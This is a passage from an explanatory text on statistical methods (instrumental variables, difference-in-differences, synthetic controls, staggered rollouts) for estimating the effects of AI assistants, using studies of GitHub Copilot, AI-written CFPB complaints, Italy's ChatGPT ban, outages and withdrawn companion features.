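Companies can use the same analysis when they offer a tool to a random group of employees. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes three experiments with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. It is a different product from the workplace assistant discussed earlier. The experiments covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Microsoft and Accenture gave a random group access several months before everyone else, and the manufacturer invited teams in random order over about six weeks.

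At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails about five months later raised the figure to 42.5%. By the rule above, this reduced the sample needed from about 140 times what full compliance would require to less than 6 times. The company ended the experiment soon afterwards because developers in the control group had heard about such tools and wanted access.

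Cui and colleagues used the random offer as an instrument for adoption and estimated that Copilot raised the number of tasks adopters completed each week by 26.1%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. They measured tasks by counting pull requests, which are packages of code submitted for review. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was statistically significant.

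The analysis gives more weight to weeks in which the groups' adoption rates differed most. This makes good use of a brief difference in adoption, but the average then depends heavily on a few months of the tool's history. When the researchers dropped this weighting and used only the weeks before the control groups at Microsoft and Accenture got access, the estimate was 20%, with a standard error of 14. The offer alone raised output by an estimated 4.7% in those weeks, with a standard error of 3.6. Neither estimate is statistically significant. The evidence that Copilot helped is reasonable, but the 26% estimate is much less certain than it seems when quoted alone, as it often is.

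The exclusion restriction is more plausible here than in the coding course, but not certain. Accenture gave developers with access a training session and asked managers to promote Copilot in their teams, so a developer might finish more tasks simply because a manager is paying more attention. The experiments measured output at work, so they don't show whether developers went home earlier or liked their jobs more.

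### What compliers reveal about everyone else

The Wald ratio measures the average effect on compliers, the people whose behavior the encouragement changed, and they may gain more or less than others. In the first section's example, struggling people gain 10 points and everyone else gains 5. If an email mainly reaches people who are doing fine, so that only a fifth of compliers are struggling, the average effect on compliers is 6 points. The average is 7.5 for the whole population and 9 for people who choose the assistant on their own.

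Different encouragements also produce different compliers. Microsoft's first email got a small group to sign up right away, and its reminders added a much larger group who had ignored the tool for months. A discount would appeal to people short of money, and a lesson would appeal to people with free time. Cui and colleagues note that the effect on compliers could be larger or smaller than the average effect. It could be larger because junior developers may both read every email and gain the most from Copilot, or smaller because the people who respond may write little code and have little to gain.

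Researchers can't identify individual compliers, but they can describe them as a group. If there are no defiers, the effect of the encouragement on use within any group is the share of compliers in that group. For example, if an email raises use by 20 percentage points among people under 30 and by 5 points among people over 60, the share of compliers is four times as high in the younger group. If the assistant's effect also differs by age, analysts can reweight the estimates to match the age mix of the whole population. This corrects for the difference in age mix but not for unmeasured differences in motivation or need.

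An employer thinking of making Copilot compulsory can't assume that the 26% rise in adopters' output would extend to never-users, the developers who ignored every invitation. Some of them may have ignored it because Copilot doesn't suit their work. If the employer only plans to repeat the same offer to similar staff, the effect of the offer itself is the better guide, since it already includes the people who won't respond.

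Always-users matter most for the questions about loneliness and distress in the first section. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night during a divorce would do so with or without an encouragement email. That person's outcome would be the same in either group of the trial and so doesn't affect the estimate. The trial could therefore show that the assistant helps compliers even while it seriously harms its most dependent users. As more people adopt assistants without being asked, the trial misses more users. In Chile, 95% of the control group were already using at least one general-purpose AI tool to study. To measure effects on always-users, researchers need something that changes existing users' access, such as a withdrawal experiment or a non-randomized instrument like a difference between regions.

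## Using regional differences as an instrument

Researchers who can't randomize an encouragement sometimes look for one that already exists. People in one town may have better internet than people in the next, or need more help with their writing, and may use assistants more for that reason alone. Such a difference can serve as an instrument, but the assumptions are harder to defend than in a trial, because nobody assigned people to towns at random.

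Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, applied this idea to 1,134,512 complaints that US consumers sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) between March 2015 and March 2024. This government agency forwards complaints to banks, lenders and credit bureaus and requires a response. The outcome was relief, which meant that the company paid the customer or helped in another way, such as correcting a credit report. Companies record this outcome, so the study avoids the generous self-ratings common in surveys of well-being.

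### Detecting AI in a complaint

Nobody recorded which consumers had used AI, so the researchers ran each complaint through commercial detection software that estimates the probability that a person wrote it. They labeled a complaint as AI-written if the software gave at least a 99% chance of AI involvement, and as human-written if it gave at most 5%. They excluded the rest from the comparison. The AI share was close to zero before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and reached 9.8% in March 2024.

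After the release, 244,407 complaints fell into one of the two groups. The published statistics imply that about 10,000 of them carried the AI label. Companies gave relief in 49.3% of the AI group and 39.9% of the human group, a raw gap of 9.4 percentage points.

*The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2023, revised February 2025), a preprint of the article, describes a test of the detector. The researchers took 100 complaints written before ChatGPT existed and had ChatGPT edit them. The median score was 0.4% for the originals and 99.7% for the edited versions, but at least a quarter of the edited versions scored below 96% and would have missed the cut-off. A second detector flagged around 3% of pre-ChatGPT complaints, presumably almost all of them wrongly. The two detectors agreed on 94.1% of complaints over one year, but software that labelled every complaint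 as human-written would have agreed with the second detector about 95% of the time, because that detector flagged only about 5% of complaints that year.

Random labeling errors make the two groups more alike and shrink the gap between them, but other errors could widen it. If the software mistakes formal human writing for AI writing, and companies respond well to formal writing, part of the 9.4 points is not due to AI.

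### Two-stage residual inclusion

The first instrument is the share of households in a zip code with internet access, since people can't easily use ChatGPT without it. The second is the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, since people who are less sure of their English have more reason to want help. Both figures come from census surveys for 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT. Shin and colleagues combined them in a method called two-stage residual inclusion, which works as follows:

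1. Predict the chance p that each complaint is AI-written. The prediction uses the two instruments, the month, the state, the financial product, the type of problem, and the zip code's income, education, employment and number of households.
2. Calculate a residual for each complaint. Take 1 if it is AI-written or 0 if it is human, subtract p, and divide by √(p(1 − p)). When p is 4%, an AI complaint has a residual of 4.9 and a human one has −0.2.
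3. Predict relief from AI use, the residual and the same background variables, along with 384 numbers that summarize the meaning of the complaint's text.

The residual captures reasons for using AI that aren't in the data, such as a weak case or a lack of confidence. If people with weak cases use AI more, the last step should show that complaints with high residuals get relief less often. The residual's coefficient then accounts for this disadvantage, and the coefficient on AI use measures the effect of AI. By this method's estimate, AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.9 to 8.9).

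### Negative selection and the raw gap

The residual's coefficient was negative, meaning that among people whose measured circumstances were similar, those less likely to get relief without AI were more likely to use it. This pattern, called negative selection, seems to contradict the other results. It should make the raw gap smaller than the effect of AI, but the gap (9.4) is larger than the effect (6.9).

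Measured and unmeasured differences affect the comparison in opposite directions. The tables report most results in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of relief divided by the chance of no relief. In the preprint, Shin and colleagues give the raw gap between AI complaints and others as 0.381. It fell to 0.225 when they compared complaints from the same month and zip code, and to 0.199 when they also compared the same type of problem. AI complaints therefore came disproportionately from times and places in which companies were granting more relief anyway.

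| Comparison | Log-odds | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 0.381 | 9.4 |
| Adjusted for measured differences | 0.199 | About 4 |
| Also corrected for unmeasured differences | 0.339 | 6.9 |

The figure of about 4 points assumes the same ratio of points to log-odds as in the last row. On these estimates, measured differences add about 5 points to the raw gap and unmeasured differences subtract about 3. The last two rows use somewhat different background variables, but the residual's coefficient gives nearly the same estimate for the unmeasured differences. The coefficient is −0.005 in the model that produced the 6.9, and the residuals of AI and human complaints differ by about 5, which implies a disadvantage of about 2.6 points.

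The study's estimate implies that, without AI, AI users would have got relief in 42.4% of cases (49.3 − 6.9), still more than the 39.9% for everyone else. They would have done worse only in comparison with people who had similar complaints. The residual's coefficient concerns who uses AI, not how much each user gains, so it can't support Shin and colleagues' further claim that AI is an "equalizer" that gives the largest gains to people who would have struggled most.

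### How much the instruments contribute

The correction for unmeasured differences depends on the instruments, and these two barely change AI use. In the preprint, the share of residents speaking another language averages about 4% in the lowest fifth of zip codes and 60% in the highest. The method's first step estimates that a difference that large raises AI use by only about 0.6 percentage points. If AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 points, the share of complaints that get relief should differ by 0.04 points between those two groups. With a fifth of the complaints in each group, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.3 points, many times larger than the difference.

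Dividing the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on use, as in the Wald ratio, gives an estimate of AI's effect with a standard error of about 50 percentage points. Using all the data and both instruments might reduce that to about 40, but the published interval implies a standard error of 1 percentage point.

The additional precision probably comes from the formula for the residual. The first step uses a curved model, so the residual can add information even without the instruments. In a straight-line model without the instruments, the residual would only repeat what AI use and the background variables already contain. In the curved model, an AI complaint has a residual of about 10 if its predicted chance of being AI-written was 1%, and 3 if it was 10%. The method can therefore return a precise estimate even when the instruments contribute almost nothing, but that estimate mostly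 depends on whether unexpected AI complaints did worse than expected ones.

AI complaints from months with little AI use might do worse because of negative selection, but detector error could also explain it. Suppose the software wrongly flags 0.2% of human complaints. In a month when it flags 1% of complaints, about a fifth of the AI labels are wrong, and in a month when it flags 10%, only about 2% are. AI complaints from the first month would do worse on average because more of them were actually written by people, and this would look like negative selection in the model's estimates. ChatGPT may also have become more useful over the period, or people may have got better at using it.

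Two other results support the same conclusion. The estimate was 0.338 with internet access as the only instrument, 0.338 with only language and 0.339 with both. Two weak instruments that affect different people should give noticeably different answers, so such close agreement is what one would expect if neither instrument mattered much. In the preprint, Shin and colleagues also tried other formulas for the residual. AI multiplied the odds of relief by 1.6 with the standard formula, and by 3.7 and 7.3 with two alternatives. The effect was positive each time, but its size depended heavily on the formula.

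The evidence that complaints written with AI do better than similar ones written without it, by perhaps 4 points, is therefore stronger than the evidence that the difference is 6.9 points.

### Other paths from place to relief

Even a strong instrument would fail if language or connectivity affected relief other than through AI. Well-connected zip codes tend to be richer. Public Citizen's *Study finds the average successful complaint to the CFPB complaint database* describes a study which found that consumers with more income and education more often ask for refunds and attach documents, and that companies respond to this. Shin and colleagues adjusted for the zip code's average income and education but had no data on the person complaining. Someone with limited English might also leave out an important date, which would make relief less likely.

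People in different places may also deal with different companies. The estimate in Shin and colleagues' preprint fell from 0.473 to 0.188 when they compared complaints against the same company, for the 200 companies with the most complaints. Much of the apparent effect may therefore reflect which company people complained about.

The article replies that complaint handlers are supposed to focus on the customer's account and are unlikely to look up language statistics for a zip code. That is surely right, but the more serious worry is that people in different zip codes have different cases. The article addresses this more directly by adjusting for 384 numbers that summarize each text. But AI also changes the text. If ChatGPT reminds Ana to ask for a refund, and the request wins her case, adjusting for the content of her complaint removes some of the benefit she got from AI from the estimate.

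Shin and colleagues also ran a falsification test, which looks for an effect where there should be none if the theory is right. They used 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, before ChatGPT was available. If language or internet access affected relief by another path, it should have predicted relief in those years too, but neither did. In the preprint, which did not adjust for the text, internet access had narrowly failed the same test when used alone. The new result therefore depends on those 384 numbers capturing whatever was different about complaints from poorly connected areas.

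The test also can't detect a problem of realistic size that is still large enough to matter. For language, its 95% interval runs from −0.043 to +0.063 in log-odds, so moving from a zip code where nobody speaks another language at home to one where everybody does could change relief by anywhere from about −0.9 to +1.3 percentage points. The expected effect of the same move through AI is less than 0.1 points, so another path could have ten times the effect of AI and still pass the test.

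As a further check, Shin and colleagues compared zip codes with at least one AI-written complaint to zip codes with none. After ChatGPT's release, the share of complaints that got relief rose by 5.7 percentage points more in the zip codes with AI-written complaints. That difference is too large to be the effect of AI alone. If AI wrote a tenth of the complaints in those places, it would have had to raise each one's chance of relief by 57 points.

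### Three experiments on wording

The experiments don't depend on instruments. In them, 1,010 people recruited online played complaint handlers. They read a random mixture of real complaints and versions that ChatGPT had edited without changing the facts, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. In one example from Mint's *Why you should let AI write your next customer complaint*, by Minkyu Shin, "I got aggravated with it" became "Frustrated by these issues".

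Editing raised the average rating by 0.31 in the first experiment and by 0.32 in the second, whose participants had worked in finance. In the third, which used edited and original complaints of similar length, the gain was 0.17 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.31). These differences are meaningful, because in a pilot study, complaints that had won money in real life scored 0.55 higher than those that had won nothing.

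Participants were randomly assigned a version to read, so this is good evidence that clearer writing makes readers more sympathetic. It doesn't show how often a company would change its decision, because the participants weren't spending an employer's money and were asked about money, which companies rarely pay. Helhoski and VanderKnyff report in *It Just Got Harder to Make a Financial Complaint (And Get Relief)* that fewer than 1% of complaints led to monetary relief in 2024, down from 4% in 2019. Almost all the relief in the main study was probably non-monetary, such as changes to a credit report, and sympathy may matter less for that kind. The CFPB says companies have applied the label "non-monetary relief" inconsistently, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul Of Consumer Complaint System*.

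The researchers also made sure that ChatGPT kept to the facts, which people using it at home may not do. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports a warning from the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. The service found that up to a third of a sample of recent complaints appeared to rely heavily on AI, and some took staff a long time to verify. An advantage that AI gave in 2023, when few people used it for complaints, may have shrunk since.

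The article acknowledges that AI may lead some people to complain who otherwise wouldn't. If Ana would never have written to the CFPB without ChatGPT, she would almost certainly have received no relief without it. Comparing her with people who wrote their own complaints could make AI look useless even if she gained a great deal. To measure this gain, researchers would have to follow people with financial problems whether or not they complained, but the CFPB's data cover only those who did. Studying newer complaints will also be harder, because the agency has announced that it will stop publishing consumers' accounts, according to ProPublica's *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*.

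## Bans, outages and withdrawn features

The differences between zip codes in the previous section barely changed how many people used AI. A ban or an outage can cut off a whole country within hours, usually for reasons unrelated to how its users' lives are going. Researchers still need a comparison group, because holidays, the weather and other things can change in the same weeks.

### Difference-in-differences

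Suppose Italy bans an assistant for the whole of April and France doesn't. Researchers ask freelancers in both countries whether they met their goals for the month:

| | March | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 60% | 54% | −6 |
| France | 50% | 48% | −2 |
| Italy minus France | +10 | +6 | −4 |

Difference-in-differences estimates the ban's effect by subtracting the French change from the Italian one, which gives −6 − (−2) = −4 percentage points. Using the Italian change alone would put the effect at −6 points, but French freelancers also had a worse April, perhaps because of Easter. Comparing the two countries only in April would make the ban look helpful, because Italians were 6 points ahead that month, but they had been further ahead before the ban.

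The comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the ban the Italian figure would have changed by as much as the French one. The two countries can start at different levels, because any constant difference between them cancels. If longer Easter holidays among Italian freelancers would have lowered the Italian figure by 5 points anyway, the ban lowered it by only 1 point. The result also depends on whether the trends are assumed to be parallel in points or in proportion. The French share fell by 4% of its starting value, and the same proportional fall in Italy would have been 2.4 points, which makes the effect of the ban −3.6 points instead of −4.

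Researchers use an event-study plot to check whether the countries' trends were parallel before the ban. The plot shows how the gap between the countries in each period differs from the gap in a reference period, usually the last one before the ban. If the trends were parallel, the points before the ban should lie close to zero. A drop when the ban starts and a recovery when it ends would then be good evidence of an effect. However, flat points before the ban can't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel without it, and wide confidence intervals can hide a sizeable drift.

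When no single country resembles the affected one, researchers can build a synthetic control, which is an average of unaffected countries weighted to match the affected country before the event. If 50% of French freelancers and 65% of Spanish ones met their goals in March, one-third France plus two-thirds Spain gives 60%, the Italian figure. To be convincing, the match would have to hold over many months. As a check, researchers can repeat the procedure for every unaffected country as if it had imposed the ban. If there are 25 countries in all and the ban did nothing, Italy would still have the largest gap between its actual and synthetic results about one time in 25.

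### Three analyses of Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until April 28. To study the effects of the block, economists used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it publicly records the daily activity of millions of users.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported within weeks that the ban had halved Italian developers' output for two days. A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found no overall effect on output and an increase among less experienced developers. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found a fall in output, concentrated among the least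 experienced.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | About 8,200 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 before matching |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Main window | 2 working days before and after | 4 working days before and after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
| Main outcome | Any software release that day | Any coding output that day | Number of coding actions per week |
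| Result | About 50% fewer releases | No overall effect | 6.4% fall |

The 50% figure applies only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that developers publish for others to install, and only to developers who listed an employer or other organization. The sample included about 960 such Italians. On a typical day 2.4% of such developers published a release, so we would expect about 46 cases over two days, and a 50% drop means about 23 fewer. The paper's main table has 16 estimates of the ban's effect, covering four outcomes, two groups of users and two periods. Only this one is significant at the 5% level, which could easily happen by chance.

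Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) measured whether each developer produced anything on a given day. About 23% did, and the ChatGPT ban changed that share by +0.6 percentage points (95% interval −0.9 to +2.1). Among people whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, about half the sample, the share rose by roughly 2 points, and project owners also accepted more of their code. The paper suggests that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing down people who weren't skilled enough to spot them. These developers did no better than expected in two placebo tests, which set the start of the ban a week earlier or just before Easter 2022.

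Bonabi and colleagues counted new projects, code updates and proposed changes over 16 weeks. Output fell by 6.4% during the ban (95% interval about 2% to 10%) and returned to its earlier level afterwards. In a check limited to the first week, output fell by 8.7%. Over the whole ban, it fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users and did not change significantly among the others.

### Why they disagree

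The papers measure different outcomes, which explains part of the disagreement. If Ana usually updates her code ten times a day and manages only five without ChatGPT, her number of actions halves but her number of active days doesn't change. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky found broadly similar results when they also counted actions. The papers also define inexperienced developers differently, one as the newest half of accounts and the other as the newest quarter. Both could be right if the ban hurt the newest users and helped those slightly ahead of them, but nothing in either paper suggests such a sharp reversal.

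A longer window doesn't resolve the conflict either. The weekly estimates in *Beyond Code* already show output 7.9% lower in the first week of the ban than in the week before. Those are almost the same two weeks in which the other paper found no overall fall. The remaining differences look minor. Only one analysis includes weekends and Good Friday, and the two use different comparison countries. If such choices can determine whether an analysis finds a fall of 8%, neither estimate is very secure.

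The weekly estimates also show how much the 6.4% depends on the choice of baseline. Averaged over four weeks at a time, Italian output relative to France and Portugal was:

| Period | Relative output (last week before the ban = 0) |
|---|---|
| 8 to 5 weeks before the ban | +4.2% |
| 4 to 1 weeks before | −0.7% |
| During the ban | −4.7% |
| 4 weeks after | +0.8% |

Italian output had already slipped by nearly 5% before anyone lost access, so the estimated effect of the ban depends on which earlier weeks it is compared with. The main analysis uses all eight, whose average is about +1.8%, and gives a fall of roughly 6.4%. Compared with only the last four weeks before the ban, the fall is about 4%. Bonabi and colleagues conclude that the trends were parallel because no single week before the ban differs significantly from the reference week, but the weekly estimates have standard errors of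 about 4 points, which are too large to detect a drift of this size. The recovery after the ban is better evidence for an effect, since a continuing downward drift would not have reversed itself.

Holidays may have contributed to the fall in output. It was concentrated in the ban's first week, just before Easter, and its fourth (7.4%), while output in the third week was almost normal. The fourth week included Liberation Day, a public holiday in Italy, which fell on a Tuesday, so some people may have taken Monday off as well. Portugal has a holiday on the same date but France doesn't, and about 80% of the comparison users were French before matching. The analysis adjusts for the number of official working days, which wouldn't capture an extra day's leave.

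Both research teams calculated uncertainty as if each Italian developer were an independent observation. This accounts for differences between individuals, but not for events such as a holiday or a heat wave, which affect all the developers at once. Because only one country had a ban, these events can't be averaged out across countries. The true margin of error is therefore wider than the published intervals, and adding another 50,000 users wouldn't reduce the uncertainty these events cause.

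One result in *Beyond Code* is especially hard to attribute to ChatGPT. Developers' participation in code reviews and discussions didn't change detectably during the ban, but in the four weeks afterwards it was 9.6% higher than before the ban. The abstract presents this as a benefit of having access. But developers had the same access before and after the ban, so access alone can't explain the increase. They may have been catching up on postponed work, or something else may have changed in Italy in May.

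### How evasion dilutes the estimate

Italians could get around the ChatGPT ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used a generalized form of synthetic control, built from other EU countries, to estimate what Italian demand for such tools would have been without the ban. Search interest in VPNs, on Google's scale from 0 to 100, was 52 points higher than expected on the first working day and 21 points higher on average over the week. The number of people using Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%. Neither figure measures how many people reached ChatGPT.

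Suppose 30% of Italian developers used ChatGPT for coding, and losing it reduces a user's output by 20%. If nobody evades the ban, average output falls by 0.30 × 20 = 6%. If 40% of users turn on a VPN, it falls by 3.6%. If 80% do, it falls by 1.2%, which is too small for any of these studies to distinguish from zero. The same average fall can also reflect very different effects on users. A fall of 6.4% would mean a 21% loss for each user if all users stopped, but a 36% loss for each one who stopped if only 60% did. Dividing the average fall by the share of developers who stopped because of the ban gives the Wald ratio again, with the ban as the instrument, but researchers don't know that share.

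Kreitmeir and Raschky describe their 2024 estimates as a lower bound because some people evaded the ban. That holds only if evasion has no effect of its own. Someone who spends Monday morning installing a VPN gets less done that day even though she keeps ChatGPT, and the earlier paper gives this explanation for the brief drop in releases. Bonabi and colleagues limited one analysis to the first week, assuming few people would have a VPN by then, but the search data suggest that many were setting one up that week.

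The ban did apparently reduce AI use in at least one profession, financial analysis. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues applied detection software to analysts' writing. During the ban, the software detected less AI use by analysts in Italy, who also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Comparing analysts of the same company helps rule out bad news about it as the cause, since that would affect both groups.

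Rival tools could also dilute the estimates, and the programming papers disagree about which ones were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot remained accessible. According to Bonabi and colleagues, neither Claude nor Bard had launched in the EU yet, which seems right, but Copilot and Microsoft's Bing Chat were available. They checked for switching to Copilot by comparing projects in programming languages that it fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported group and 8.5% in the other. Switching by some developers would produce this pattern, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

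All these studies measure work. In a study of Italians' well-being during the ban, the effect would have been far more diluted, because most Italians didn't use ChatGPT in early 2023. If 5% used it, half of them evaded the ban, and losing access changed the well-being of the other half by 0.3 standard deviations, the national average would have changed by 0.0075 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb for holdouts, detecting that would take about 280,000 people per group, before allowing for the extra noise in comparing changes. To avoid this dilution, researchers would have needed to survey known users before the ban, which nobody had reason to expect.

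### Outages and their timing

Outages avoid some of these problems. Users can't prepare for a server fault or get around it with a VPN. The timing of the fault usually has nothing to do with their lives, so researchers can compare what people do during an outage with what they do at similar times when the service works.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, studied US stock trading during eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. The outages occurred during trading hours and lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours. According to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, they occurred on different days and at different times, and the researchers searched news reports to check that no other service failed at the same time. Trading volume fell, mostly from about 30 minutes into an outage. If investors had been using ChatGPT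 to place orders, volume should have dropped at once, so the delay suggests that they used it to digest information. Consistent with this, the fall was larger for companies that had just released news.

The size of the fall is less clear. Chong gives it as roughly 10% of average volume, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, a later article from the same university, gives roughly 6%. Xiaoxue He's separate analysis, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, covers 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 and finds that individual investors' trading fell by 5.6%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 10%. The result held when days with company news or major economic announcements were left out, and a placebo test found no effect. Two teams have now found a fall using overlapping periods, which is fairly good evidence that investors were relying on ChatGPT. It doesn't show that relying on it made them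 better off, because individual investors often lose money by trading too much, and some may have gained by trading less during an outage.

The timing of an outage isn't always random, because heavy demand can overload the servers. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites data from Downdetector, a website where people report faults. Across four major AI apps, days with unusually many reports rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, with Claude accounting for 39 of the 51. The article links the increase to growing use and heavier workloads.

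An outage caused by heavy use could mislead researchers. When ChatGPT went down in December 2024, Asia Business Daily's *High School and University Students' Assignments Causing ChatGPT Outage?* reported speculation that American students finishing their end-of-term work had overloaded it. OpenAI later blamed a faulty deployment of monitoring software. But if the students had been responsible, researchers surveying them during the outage might have mistaken exam stress for an effect of losing ChatGPT. Comparing them with classmates who don't use ChatGPT would help, as would excluding outages that the company attributes to overload.

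For investors, overload would probably bias the result the other way. A market crash might send so many people to ChatGPT that it fails, but a crash also raises trading volume, so outages caused this way would make the fall in trading look smaller than it is.

Outages end within hours, which is their main limitation for studying effects on people's lives. If ChatGPT goes down while Ana is writing a job application, she can send it the next morning, and her chance of getting the job hardly changes. Even a large drop in her output that afternoon is weak evidence about a year without the assistant, during which she might find another tool or get better at writing applications herself. Multiplying the afternoon's loss by the number of afternoons in a year would count the disruption to her plans every day, although she would soon stop planning around ChatGPT. An outage also affects only people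 who wanted to use the assistant at that moment, so the results mostly reflect heavy users.

No outage study appears to have measured an effect on well-being, loneliness or regret. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* analyzes Reddit posts about the 2024 outage and describes frustration, anxiety and jokes, but people who weren't bothered by the outage had little reason to post. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study of knowledge workers going without language models. Diaries are useful for finding out what people miss, but not for estimating an effect. Researchers could get closer to an estimate by sending volunteers short mood surveys at random times over several months, then comparing how much heavy and light users' moods change when an outage occurs. This would measure how a few hours' interruption affects mood, including any frustration it causes.

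### Companions that changed or disappeared

When a company withdraws a feature for good, users lose it for much longer than in an outage. The best-known withdrawals affected people who had become attached to a chatbot.

In February 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and many users complained that their companion had become cold or had turned into someone else. In March it restored the feature for people who had joined before February 1. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), by Julian De Freitas, the last author of the Flourish trial, and colleagues, found that the change led users to feel their companion was no longer the same individual. This feeling predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the new version. The study is stronger evidence than the complaints alone, but it measured users' reactions to the loss, not how their lives went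 afterwards.

Replika's cut-off date could support a further comparison. Users who joined on January 31 got the feature back, while those who joined on February 2 didn't, and neither group could have known that the date would matter. The two groups are probably similar, so a difference in their later well-being would be evidence of the feature's effect. But they had known their companions for only a few days when the feature disappeared, so they are a poor guide to people who had been attached for years.

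The companion service Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, following lawsuits by parents. A natural design would compare the change in well-being among 17-year-old users with the change among 18-year-old users, who kept access. The parallel-trends assumption may not hold, because many 18-year-olds are leaving school or starting college. Like Italians with VPNs, minors who lied about their age or moved to another chatbot would dilute the estimate. Character.AI also announced the change about four weeks ahead and limited minors' chat time until then, so some of the effect would have occurred before the official date. Parents who read about the lawsuits may also have restricted their children's other apps in the same weeks.

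OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but soon brought it back for paying customers after an outcry. It retired the model in February 2026. The first removal came without warning, which helps a before-and-after comparison, but it was brief, and GPT-5 arrived on the same day. By the final retirement, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. If losing it lowered those users' well-being by a whole standard deviation, the average over all users would fall by only 0.001 standard deviations. An average could miss severe harm to them, so researchers would have to recruit them specifically.

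For Character.AI and GPT-4o, the published evidence as of October 2026 seems to consist mainly of complaints, petitions and interviews. These show that some people were in real distress, but they can't show how common the distress was, because users who felt relieved or didn't care had less reason to write anything.

### Losing a companion and having had one

Even a perfect study of a withdrawn companion would mostly measure the harm of losing it. Ana's emails in the earlier section showed that stopping isn't the reverse of starting, and with companions the two effects can have opposite signs. Here are two invented people, with loneliness scored from 0 to 100:

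| | If they had never had a companion | With the companion | A week after losing it | A year after losing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion eased loneliness | 60 | 50 | 65 | 60 |
| Companion deepened loneliness | 40 | 50 | 65 | 40 |

Both people have a loneliness score of 50 before the change and 65 a week later. If similar users who kept their companion stayed at 50, a difference-in-differences study with a week's follow-up would find that losing the companion raised loneliness by 15 points for each person. This result doesn't show that the companion had been good for both, because having it had lowered loneliness by 10 points for one person and raised it by 10 for the other.

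The 15 points are still a harm, and a company planning to retire a model should want to know about it. It might find that several months' notice or a gradual change reduces the distress. But the company can't use the figure to decide whether to offer the companion to new users. That decision requires the difference between the first two columns, which the company could estimate more directly with a holdout of people who have never had a companion.

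Longer follow-up would help tell the two cases apart, because after a year one person is back at 60 and the other has dropped to 40. This works only if people eventually return to where they would have been without the companion. Someone who let friendships lapse while using it might remain lonelier for years, and someone who practiced difficult conversations with it might stay better off. Many people would also have found another chatbot by then, so the study would be comparing two companions.

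## Staggered rollouts

Studies of withdrawn features mostly measure the effect of losing an assistant. Researchers can study the effect of getting one when a launch gives people access at different times. Companies and universities often launch in waves because they are short of trainers or licenses. Until the last wave gets access, some people have the assistant and others are still waiting for it.

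People waiting for access make a better comparison group than non-users in a survey, because they haven't decided against the assistant. They may still differ from the people who got access first, depending on how the organization chose the order.

### Who goes first

Suppose a job center gives job-seekers an assistant in three waves, in February, March and April. If it assigns them to waves by lottery, the waves should be alike on average. Setting the order by logistics, such as trainers' schedules, can be nearly as good if those schedules are unrelated to how job-seekers are doing. Researchers can check whether the waves were following similar trends before the launch.

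The comparison is much weaker if the neediest people get the assistant first, because of regression to the mean. If the February wave's success rate has just fallen from its usual 50% to 40%, a return to 50% could make an assistant with no effect appear to add 10 percentage points.

Giving the keenest people the assistant first can cause a similar problem, because they may already be improving faster than everyone else, and difference-in-differences cancels only a constant lead. Keen people may also gain more from the assistant. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) treats this as a form of selective timing. The estimate could then be right for the February wave but too high for later ones.

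### When early adopters serve as controls

Even with a perfect lottery, a standard analysis can get the answer badly wrong. Suppose the three waves are the same size, and 50% of each would meet their goal every month without the assistant. With it, the success rate rises by 2 points in the first month, 6 in the second and 12 in the third, as people learn to use it:

| | January | February | March | April |
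|---|---|---|---|---|
| February wave | 50% | 52% | 56% | 62% |
| March wave | 50% | 50% | 52% | 56% |
| April wave | 50% | 50% | 50% | 52% |

For many years, economists usually analyzed such data with a two-way fixed-effects regression:

Y = (a constant for each wave) + (a constant for each month) + β × D

Here Y is the success rate, D is 1 if the wave has access that month and 0 otherwise, and β is meant to be the assistant's effect. The average effect over the six cells with access is 5 points. The regression gives β = −0.6, so a helpful assistant looks slightly harmful.

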